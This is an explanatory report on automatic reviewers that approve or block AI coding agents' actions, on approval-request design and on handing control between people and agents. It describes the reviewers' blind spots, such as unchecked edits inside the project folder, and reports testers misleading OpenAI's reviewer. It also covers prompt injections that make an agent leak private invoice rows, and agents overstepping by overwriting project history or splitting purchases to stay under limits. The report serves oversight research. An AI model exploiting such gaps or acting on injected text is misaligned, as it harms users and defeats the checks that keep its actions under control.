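Anthropic calls its reviewer "auto mode". According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), many actions never reach it. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. Narrow permission rules still apply, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as a rule that allows every Python command. The reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, checks web requests, changes outside the project folder, and shell commands that no remaining rule covers.

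The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% on a separate set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

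The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because an agent could give a persuasive but wrong reason for an action. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files that the agent has read, which keeps planted instructions away from it. Without this material, the classifier lacks context. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

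OpenAI designed its reviewer for Codex differently. It checks only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and tool results, and can look up missing facts itself. This gives it a better chance of working out what an action would do, but also exposes it to anything an attacker has planted in those results. Trębacz and colleagues found cases where testers misled the reviewer into approving commands.

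Anthropic's classifier normally doesn't check edits inside the project folder, and OpenAI's doesn't check commands that stay inside the Codex sandbox, so both can miss harmful actions.

### When the user has to decide again

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. The user can also find the blocked action in a list and approve a retry. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and the user gets approval requests again. Approving the requested action turns auto mode back on.

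Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba, returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, according to its documentation page *Auto Mode*.

Automatic review leaves the user with far fewer decisions. In OpenAI's snapshot, Codex found a safer alternative after four of the reviewer's seven refusals and asked the user about the other three. Without the reviewer, it would have asked 720 times.

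The remaining decisions may be difficult, though, because they concern actions that the agent keeps proposing and the reviewer keeps blocking. In the tester experiment, people approved 800 of the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked, or 85%. If auto mode showed such commands to the same people in the same form, they would approve most of them. People may take more care over a request that follows several blocks, but the experiment didn't include any such requests.

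Anthropic therefore doesn't let users approve some actions with a quick click. The classifier should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Any "ask" rules that users have written still apply in auto mode.

Limits that users type into the conversation are less dependable. If a user writes "don't push", meaning the agent shouldn't upload its changes to the shared project, the classifier treats this as a reason to block the upload. But a summary of a long conversation can omit the instruction, as with the €150 hotel limit. Anthropic recommends a permission rule for any limit that must hold.

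Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. The reviewer doesn't replace those questions, because it checks only for harmful or unauthorised actions. If the agent guessed wrongly about what the user would like, such as the format of a report, the reviewer would let the mistake through.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

The error rates of automatic reviewers depend heavily on the test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, created synthetic attacks on auto mode for Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier in response. The share of all Apollo's attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

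In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave auto mode a much harder test in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for work on software infrastructure in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. They then judged 253 of the agent's actions one by one.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
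| Anthropic's tester experiment | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic's real employee sessions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's invented data leaks | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| Apollo's attacks, after the fixes | 7% | Not reported |
| OpenAI's invented cases of overstepping, in Codex | 9.7% | Not applicable |
| Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, reviewed actions only | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI also reports that Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so it can't have blocked many harmless ones.

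Ji and colleagues found that auto mode missed 81.0% of dangerous actions, counting those that skipped review. More than a third of all actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never checked. The researchers attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the kind of work tested, and don't consider the results contradictory. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model and given it more information about the project, so the current version may do better.

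In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, its classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed change to a shared project, and the agent might overwrite the project's history. The request is about the same piece of work, but it doesn't authorise the overwriting. Such errors help to explain why ambiguous tasks are hard, since both the agent and the reviewer have to guess what the user meant.

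A reviewer, whether a person or a model, can also fail because the command in the approval request doesn't show what will happen. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it might remove only the temporary files in one project and the source code as well in another.

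Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool with a hidden harmful effect. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. On 682 more varied tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. The researchers used another company's model in place of Anthropic's classifier, so the results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product people use. The runs without approval also used a different harness.

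The paper's own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container and records which files the command changes, what secrets it reads and where it tries to connect. A model then compares these effects with the user's request, and Caper keeps or undoes the changes. The harm rate fell to 7.8% on the tasks with hidden effects and 6.7% on the others.

Caper also made fewer false alarms. Each task with a hidden effect had a harmless twin with the same request and command. The reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the twins without the record of effects, but only 1.0% with it. The method suits commands that change local files. Caper blocks outside connections during the trial run because it can't undo their effects, so it can't test sending an email.

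### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the results supported a change it wanted to make. It also doesn't say how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in the tester experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% from employees' sessions makes excessive blocking an unlikely explanation for the 89%, but the 0.4% came from an earlier version and from different work.

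The testers also had little to lose, whereas developers working on their own code might look harder at a command that could delete it. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Even a fairly large error would not close the gap. If real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch only 41%.

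A bigger difference is that developers know what they meant. Someone who said "clean up old branches" knows whether that included the copies their colleagues use, while the classifier has to infer it from the conversation. The testers couldn't use this advantage much, because the dangerous command had nothing to do with their own plans. It would matter most on ambiguous tasks like those Ji and colleagues used, but they didn't compare auto mode with people. The strong evidence that the reviewer beats ordinary users therefore covers only clearly dangerous commands.

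Records of real use support the experiment's result, but they are weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs overall.

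Anthropic also commissioned a comparison with Codex from the company Trajectory Labs, which made 720 prompt injection attempts against each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewer. Most of this difference seems to come from the underlying models. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models without a reviewer, so auto mode had almost no attacks left to stop. OpenAI's reviewer had more attacks to stop, since 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in full-access mode. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

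All these comparisons are with what users typically do. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. In August it still advised people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers depend on).

### From an option to the default

Despite these limits, automatic review, which was optional in March, became the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans on August 14. Large companies on the Enterprise plan still had to switch it on.

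That exception didn't last long. A later edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that auto mode is the starting mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions from version 2.1.283. That version was out by September 28, when Aleinikov (2026) wrote about it in *Claude Code Modes Compared*. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed in November that the default applied on every plan. Sessions that run without a person present still start in manual mode, as do those set up under US health privacy rules.

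Anthropic scheduled the same change to most Claude apps for late October, bringing automatic review to many people who don't write code. Anthropic used its findings from Claude Code to improve the reviewer across its products, but the published figures are only for Claude Code. They don't show how well the reviewer would judge an email to a client, where the harm may come from a promise or a tactless sentence.

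### People using compromised agents

The testers in Anthropic's experiment saw the dangerous command before they approved it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a harder situation, in which an attacker has compromised the agent and the user sees only its messages and results. They recruited 303 people online, most of whom used AI systems frequently or every day. Each person did three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or planning a trip. In every task, the agent acted against the user's interests, for example by recommending the wrong candidate or leaking private information.

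Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among people who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed the attack, and 2.7% could describe what had gone wrong. The 8.6% is a high estimate because it includes people who answered "unsure".

Before the tasks, about three-quarters of participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI, but they did no better than the rest. Technical specialists did slightly worse than general users, at 6.8% compared with 9.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that specialists concentrated on the quality of the work and didn't question how the agent had produced it. The difference is small, so it's safer to conclude that expertise didn't help.

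Stronger warnings helped. A reminder beside every reply raised the share who noticed to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. But the paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes (101, 103 and 99 people in one place, and 183, 60 and 60 in another), so these differences are less certain than they look.

The alert worked best when people could easily check the result. It raised the share who noticed the problem from 6.3% to 40% in a cover letter task and from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task. It made much less difference for trip planning (7.9% to 15%) and email (9.3% to 15%), where people had to compare many details to find the problem.

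Many people who missed the attack despite a reminder or an alert trusted AI agents more afterwards. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected, and one said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety".

The alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, and the researchers had the advantage of knowing where the attacks were. A real product would have to detect the suspicious output first. An automatic reviewer could do some of this, but it would miss some attacks and raise some false alarms, and people who see many false alarms may start to dismiss the real ones.

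## What should an approval request show?

Even an attentive user can approve a harmful action if the request doesn't show what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A prompt injection in a supplier's note gets the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

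That request looks fine because the user allowed the agent to send email, approved the auditor as a recipient and expects a file to go out. But several steps earlier, the agent filled the file with rows that the user wanted to keep private, and even a careful reader couldn't learn this from the request.

### Harm from a combination of steps

To recognise what Hossain and colleagues call a cumulative violation, a person must connect the proposed action to earlier steps. A local violation, such as an email to a forbidden address, is visible in the action itself.

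An agent can exceed a cumulative limit through individually permitted actions, even without an attacker. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that lets an agent buy office supplies for up to $100 at a time without approval, and for up to $250 a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90, which are each under $100 but total $270. If the system checks each purchase only on its own, it never requests approval. If it does request approval, "buy printer paper for $90" doesn't show that this is the third purchase of the day, so the request should also include the day's running total.

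Earlier steps sometimes determine whether a request appears at all. In another of Kurady and colleagues' examples, an insurer wants a person to review any application with three or more significant irregularities. One application starts with four. Successive steps correct an address, remove a claim as a duplicate, and classify a difference in floor area as too small to matter. Each decision is defensible, but only one irregularity is left, so nobody reviews the application. Better wording can't fix this, because no request is made. The system has to recount the irregularities from the original evidence.

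### The consequence ledger

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, around four principles:

1. **Restate the user's limit.** The screen quotes "summary totals only" exactly as the user wrote it, so the user doesn't have to remember it.
2. **Show the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from a record of what the software is about to do, and not from the agent's description. If any of them changes after approval, the system checks again.
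3. **State the combined consequence.** Just above the buttons, the screen says "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that approval would send it to the auditor.
4. **Link each claim to evidence.** The user can open the recorded steps behind the statement, and the screen marks any gaps in the record.

The screen shows the limit and the consequence together and leaves the user to judge whether the email breaks the limit.

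The statement comes from a separate program that records the agent's tool calls and tracks which files came from which. When the agent reads several files and then writes a new one, the program lists all of them as sources, even if the agent used only some. As with security labels, this means that even a correct file of totals is recorded as coming from the raw invoice rows, so the statement has to make clear whether the agent copied the rows or added them up.

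Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners also care about whether the user can undo the action, which none of the four principles covers. A request to approve an email to an auditor could add that the email can't be unsent.

### The experiment with 80 volunteers

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger on 80 unpaid volunteers, whom they recruited through social media and divided into four groups of 20. Each person judged 12 proposed actions, six legitimate and six unsafe, which makes 960 decisions in total. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Each group used a different interface:

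| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The same, plus the action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's limit and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
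| Consequence ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Out of 120 unsafe requests per group, people approved 66 with the conventional prompt, 39 with the log and 29 with the ledger. More information accounts for 27 of the 37 fewer approvals with the ledger than with the conventional prompt. Better arrangement accounts for at most the other ten, since the log and the ledger contained the same facts.

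Even those ten may be due to chance. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The evidence that the ledger saves time is slightly stronger. It saved about 5.4 seconds per decision compared with the log, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

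Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than in ordinary use. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, switching from the conventional prompt to the ledger would prevent about three unsafe approvals. People would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend more than four extra hours reading. In practice, approval fatigue would probably lead them to approve more requests, both safe and unsafe.

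The ledger is therefore better suited to a few expensive decisions than to every command. In the formula for when to ask about a single action, it raises both d, the share of unwanted actions the user catches, and q, the cost of asking. With the study's figures, d rises from 45.0% to 75.8%. For a $500 ticket with a 1% chance of being wrong, that increase is worth about $1.54 per request, but the user spends about 17 more seconds reading and wrongly refuses some additional requests. For a $5 purchase with the same chance of being wrong, the increase is worth less than two cents.

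### When the statement is wrong

The volunteers saw only correct consequence statements. Hossain and colleagues tested the program behind the statements separately, on 120 unsafe actions. It flagged 107, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. When its records were incomplete, the share of cumulative violations it found fell from 86.2% to 63.8%.

A confident but mistaken statement could be worse than none, because it may persuade people to stop checking. The links to evidence are meant to prevent this, but they help only if people open them. Hossain and colleagues propose a further study in which some of the summaries are deliberately wrong.

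The program could also block actions without asking anyone. Across two agents, the number of runs in which an attack caused unauthorised effects fell from 110 to 13 out of 240, while the number of harmless runs completed fell only from 214 to 206 out of 240. These results suggest that software should handle the violations it can detect, and that users should be asked only about cases where evidence is missing.

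### What products show

Approval requests in current products contain much less information than the ledger. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval while the agent worked, mostly by showing a raw command on one line. The table below shows hypothetical approval requests for the invoice case in the common forms.

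| Form | What the user might see | What the user couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | "Allow this action?" | Almost anything about the action |
| Raw command | A line with the auditor's address and "report.csv" | What the file contains |
| Plain summary | "Send the report to the auditor" | Whether the summary is accurate |
| File difference | The rows the agent is adding to report.csv | That the agent will later email the file |
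| Risk label | "Low risk: approved recipient" | Whether the email breaks the user's own limit |
| Whole plan | "Reconcile the invoices, then send the totals" | That the agent has since departed from the plan |

A raw command, such as `make clean && make`, is exact but may not show its effects. Microsoft's *Your first agent session*, a guide to agents in the code editor VS Code, advises users to approve a command if it "looks right". Even a harmless command can be hard to read. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the approval request contained a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the result. A line showing the old word and the new one would have been enough. YoloFS can show changes this way because it runs the command before the user reviews it.

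Plain summaries are easier to read than commands, and some products show both. Anthropic shows a Claude Code request with the description "Run the test suite" above the command `npm test`. The description helps people who can't read commands, but they have to trust it. If the agent writes the description, any misunderstanding behind the action may appear there too.

A file difference, which marks the lines an agent wants to add or remove, gives much more detail. In the invoice case it would show the private rows, but when the agent is only saving a file on the user's own computer. By the time the agent asks to send the email, the user may have forgotten the rows or never looked at them.

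In May 2026, GitHub (2026) announced an experimental VS Code feature that adds an AI-generated risk level and a short safety explanation to command requests. Such labels could help users decide which requests to read closely. But judging actions by their general risk is a poor substitute for checking them against the user's own limits. When Hossain and colleagues stopped their program from making that check, it found only 37.5% of cumulative violations, and its false alarm rate rose from 4.2% to 12.5%.

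Some products show a summary first and let users open the details. Wang and colleagues found this design in GitHub Copilot's agent mode and in Cursor's administrator settings. It keeps the request short, but the summary still has to include the fact that would make someone look further. For example, the summary "Send report.csv to the auditor" gives the user no reason to open the details.

### Lessons from browser warnings

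People were making security decisions in web browsers long before AI agents began asking for approval. *Alice in Warningland*, a field study of more than 25 million browser warnings, found that people often heed them. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites and a quarter of Chrome's. These rates aren't directly comparable with approval rates for AI agents, because most of what agents request is harmless.

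Design can change what people do without improving their understanding. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, redesigned Chrome's warning about connections that may not be private. They replaced technical terms with short, plain sentences, but in surveys most people still misunderstood the threat. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and the risky one a grey link that users had to look for. After Google released the new design, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%.

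Steering people like this makes sense when the cautious choice is usually right or causes little inconvenience. It works less well for agents' requests, because most are legitimate and refusing them stops useful work. A product could still steer users away from approving the few actions that are rarely a good idea, such as sending passwords to an unknown address.

### Friction that makes people look

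A request can also force people to slow down. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested this on people who thought they were reviewing online games. One game seemed to require new software, and for some participants the installation window named the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft" instead of Microsoft. Some versions of the window revealed the name gradually, while others made people move the mouse across it or type it before they could install anything. The best designs reduced the share of people who chose the less safe option by up to half.

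In another of their experiments, people dismissed the same window many times before an important line in it changed. Those who had to wait or act before continuing were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw an ordinary window. A follow-up study, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), measured the effect of repetition. With an ordinary window, repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to a third. It caused no such decline with two designs that made people interact with the line that changed.

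For an agent's purchase, this suggests making the user type the amount before a large payment. But friction only draws attention to the details the designer chose. In the invoice case, typing the auditor's name would confirm the one detail that was right. The user would need to consider a statement of where the rows came from, and an ordinary request doesn't include one.

Friction also works less reliably when the decision requires more judgement. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of violence risk in psychiatry. It also cites five studies with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. This supports linking claims to evidence that is quick to check.

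In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft, some with planted errors. Before judging the work, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. Those asked only about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, but the difference was significant only when compared with the "what if" group, not with people who answered no questions. In an adjusted analysis, they had lower odds of judging the work correctly than people who answered no questions.

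Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although the people who answered them accepted more faulty work than any other group. A company that asked its users to choose between the two designs would probably have picked the wrong one.

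## How is control passed between person and agent during a task?

An approval request usually offers only yes or no, and sometimes neither is right. For example, a traveller may want the hotel the agent found but a different room. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested the Microsoft research agent of that name with 12 people, and four asked for a third option when an approval request appeared.

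A handover passes control from person to agent, or back, during a task. For example, a traveller might take over the browser, change the room and let the agent continue. Mirsky and colleagues point out that researchers studied transfers of control long before language models, including what to do when the person responds late or an action is already under way.

### Starting the work

The person first hands control to the agent by giving it an instruction. The agent needs to know the goal, the limits, which decisions the person wants to keep, and anything relevant that only the person knows. In one of Mozannar and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent reasonably plans to search Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger can correct the plan before the agent starts.

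Magentic-UI gathers this information through a shared plan. It asks a question if the request is unclear, then lists the steps in plain language. The user can edit the list directly or request changes by message, and the agent starts only when the user accepts the plan. Seven of the 12 participants edited plans, mostly to add preferences, but three complained that the agent didn't apply their changes.

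*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a planning tool for scientists in which each step goes to either the person or the agent. In one example, a researcher lets the agent search for papers but draws the connections between them herself. The agent works until it reaches one of her steps, then highlights it and waits. She can also edit the agent's list of papers and have it redo the steps that follow. Because she chose the handover points, she knows in advance where the agent will need her.

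Sixteen researchers compared Cocoa with a chat window that used the same model and search tools. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat window, but their ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. In these short sessions, most people gave nearly every step to the agent, partly to see what it could do. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, such as running experiments and working out the main idea.

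Even a careful plan leaves things out, because people don't always know their preferences in advance. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent. Some users thought to name a brand of toothpaste only after they saw the agent choosing a different one.

### Taking over

Magentic-UI shows the agent's browser next to the conversation. A user can take control immediately by pausing the agent or clicking in its browser. In one of the paper's examples, an employee has the agent book a shuttle to work and takes over to pick a different seat. The agent can also hand over a step it can't complete, such as a CAPTCHA, but it is instructed to try everything else first.

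Action approval is separate from these handovers. Magentic-UI's developers label each kind of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent needs approval for actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, but doesn't need it for those that never are, such as scrolling a page. Clicks may be irreversible, so a separate model judges whether each one needs approval.

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that lets the user object to every step. The extension highlights the button the agent is about to click, explains why, and waits for up to five seconds. If the user doesn't object, the agent clicks. This is Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, and the user has a third of the time that Patriot operators had to veto a launch. Five seconds is probably enough to notice that the agent has opened the wrong menu, but not to check an order.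 A user who objects can work on the page and then press "resume" to return control to the agent, and can do this as many times as they like.

The 20 CowPilot users in the 2026 recordings took over from the agent to correct wrong clicks, break it out of loops, add preferences and deal with awkward menus. Some took control before a step they couldn't undo, especially if the agent had already failed at the task once.

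They also differed in whether they gave control back. Some stepped in briefly and early, then let the agent continue, while others alternated with it throughout. A third group stepped in rarely and usually late, and then tended to finish the job themselves. The rest almost never intervened. The researchers set their software to find four groups, so a different setting could have produced a different number.

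An agent that could predict these interventions could offer control at the right time, but they are hard to predict. Users intervened at about one step in seven, so a program that always predicted "no intervention" would have been right 85.3% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right 68.1% to 74.1% of the time. A model trained on the recordings also reached 85.3%, but it identified some of the interventions, which the program would not have done. Sixteen people rated an agent that used such predictions 36.8% higher than users had rated CowPilot, but the comparison is weak because 12 of the 16 had never used CowPilot.

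### Knowing where things stand

Someone who takes over from an agent needs to know what the agent has done, what it was about to do and what can still be undone. Human factors researchers call this situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the loss of situation awareness in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. People kept more of their awareness when they had more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause of the loss was probably the shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving answers.

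Late takeovers are hard for this reason and because early errors waste the most time, as Zhou and colleagues found. If the agent entered the wrong week for a trip thirty steps ago, the traveller has to work out which bookings and emails depend on those dates. Mirsky and colleagues note that handing a decision to a person doesn't help if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. A good summary can provide some of the context but not the expertise.

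Watching the agent may not solve the problem, because people tend to watch only what it is doing. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested 22 people on 16 shopping, social media and video tasks. Each website contained a manipulative design, such as an already ticked box to share the user's data. Participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. They supervised by watching recordings, which they could pause or skip to show disagreement, but they couldn't take over and correct anything.

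Tang and colleagues write that people did better in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, but in their table of results the share who avoided the manipulation rose in only ten. It fell in two, and in the other four everyone avoided it both alone and as supervisors. The largest improvement was for the pre-ticked box, which 33.3% avoided alone and 80% avoided as supervisors. For a page that made registration look compulsory, the share fell from 40% to 25%. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's result can change a figure by about nine percentage points.

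Supervision may not have caused all of the improvement either. Without a supervisor, Operator already avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors also often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Ending the task counted as avoiding the manipulation, but it left the task unfinished.

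The supervisors had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its browser. Eight described switching back and forth, and 13 said they had to guess the reasons for its choices. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. "I did not even see other ones," one participant said. People reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases when they supervised and 59% when they worked alone. A supervisor who then takes over knows what the agent clicked but may not know which options it passed over.

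### Handing control back

After a takeover, the agent's information may be out of date. If the employee only changed seats on the shuttle, the agent can see the new seat on the page. If they switched to a later shuttle, the agent may also need to update a calendar entry, and it must not change the booking back to the original time.

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) is a test environment in which a person and an agent can both work at any time. When either changes the shared work, the system notifies both. It also sends notifications about new messages and long periods of inactivity. Professional travel planners and data analysts compared this setup with one where they had to take turns with the agent, and 70% of each group preferred working without turns.

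| System | How the person takes control | How the agent gets the person's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI | Pauses the agent or clicks in its browser | The interface reminds the user to tell the agent about any changes |
| CowPilot | Rejects a proposed step or pauses the agent | The extension records the user's clicks and typing |
| Cocoa | Takes over a step or edits the agent's results | Later steps use the edited results |
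| Collaborative Gym | Edits the shared work at any time | The system sends the agent a notification |

Magentic-UI's reminder depends on the user remembering everything they changed. CowPilot's recording is more complete, but it contains stray clicks, so a language model first rewrites it as a list of meaningful actions. Neither a recording nor a notification shows why the person made a change. If an employee moves to a later shuttle because of a dentist's appointment, the agent might wrongly conclude that they always prefer the later one.

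*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) examines when users who make edits while an agent is still working expect it to adopt those edits, carry on independently or leave part of the task to them. The edit alone may not show which they want. Someone who rewrites the first paragraph of an agent's report may want the rest in the same style, or may just want the agent to leave that paragraph alone.

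Agents also don't always use the information they receive. Shao and colleagues examined 150 sessions in which 99 people worked with an agent on travel plans, literature reviews or data analysis. They found communication failures in 65% of sessions and failures to keep track of the situation in 40%. Some agents handled each request without considering earlier ones. One ignored a user's suggestion and kept running into the same error. These agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the rates may be lower now.

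### Joining in the planning, the execution or both

Giving people more chances to step in doesn't necessarily produce better results. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) divided 248 people into four groups and gave them six simulated everyday tasks, including exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. One group could edit the agent's plan, one could correct each action as the agent carried out the plan, one could do both, and one could do neither.

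| What people could change | Tasks carried out correctly | Average plan quality, out of 5 | Correct judgements about whether to trust the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 3.8 | 51% |
| The actions | 53% | 3.8 | 50% |
| The plan | 47% | 3.6 | 50% |
| The plan and the actions | 56% | 3.7 | 50% |

The differences in overall success were not statistically significant, but editing made the plans slightly worse on average. Three of the six plans were already perfect, so editing could only make them worse. In the alarm task, the success rate was 95% for people who could change nothing and 75% for those who could edit only the plan.

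User involvement helped when it came where the agent went wrong. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one. Nobody succeeded without editing that plan, and 10% to 13% succeeded with editing. The plan for Japan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Between 22% and 23% of people who could correct the agent's actions got the right result, compared with 3% to 6% of those who couldn't.

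He and colleagues had expected that involving people would improve their judgement of when to trust the agent, but it didn't. A correct judgement meant trusting a perfect plan or distrusting a flawed one. In the three tasks that started with a flawed plan, no more than 27% of any group judged the plan correctly, because the plans sounded plausible. Being involved also made the work more demanding, and editing plans made it more frustrating.

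The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the study appeared. A current agent would probably write fewer flawed plans, so users would have less to fix and more good plans that their edits could make worse. This is a reason to ask people for facts and preferences that only they have, such as a budget, instead of giving them a whole plan to improve. Users would still need a way to stop the agent, because even a good plan can go wrong during execution, as the one for Japan did.

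### Supervising several agents

People save little time by delegating a task if they have to watch the agent do it. The 12 participants in the Magentic-UI study therefore ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save money. A red dot marked any task that needed their input.

Five participants said they would want to use such an agent to run tasks side by side. Four participants found it easy to understand what state a task was in when they returned to it, and two found it difficult. One of the two said it was hard to go back after missing the moment when something happened. Two participants suggested adding a summary of each task's current state.

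The time a person needs to catch up on an agent's work limits how many agents they can supervise. Suppose each agent works for 12 minutes before it needs the person, who then spends three minutes on it. Each agent takes three minutes of attention out of every 15, so the person can keep at most five agents busy. If the person also needs three minutes to work out what the agent has been doing, each agent takes six minutes out of every 18, and the limit falls to three. The practical limit is lower because several agents may need help at once.

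An agent in the queue that waits for the person's answer only loses time, but one that continues after five seconds of silence, as CowPilot does, acts without supervision whenever the person is looking at a different agent.

Agents working on the same project can also interfere with one another, for example when two coding agents edit the same file, so the person has to divide the work between them as well as monitor it. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a tool for supervising several coding agents at once, addresses both.

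### Whether joint work beats either party alone

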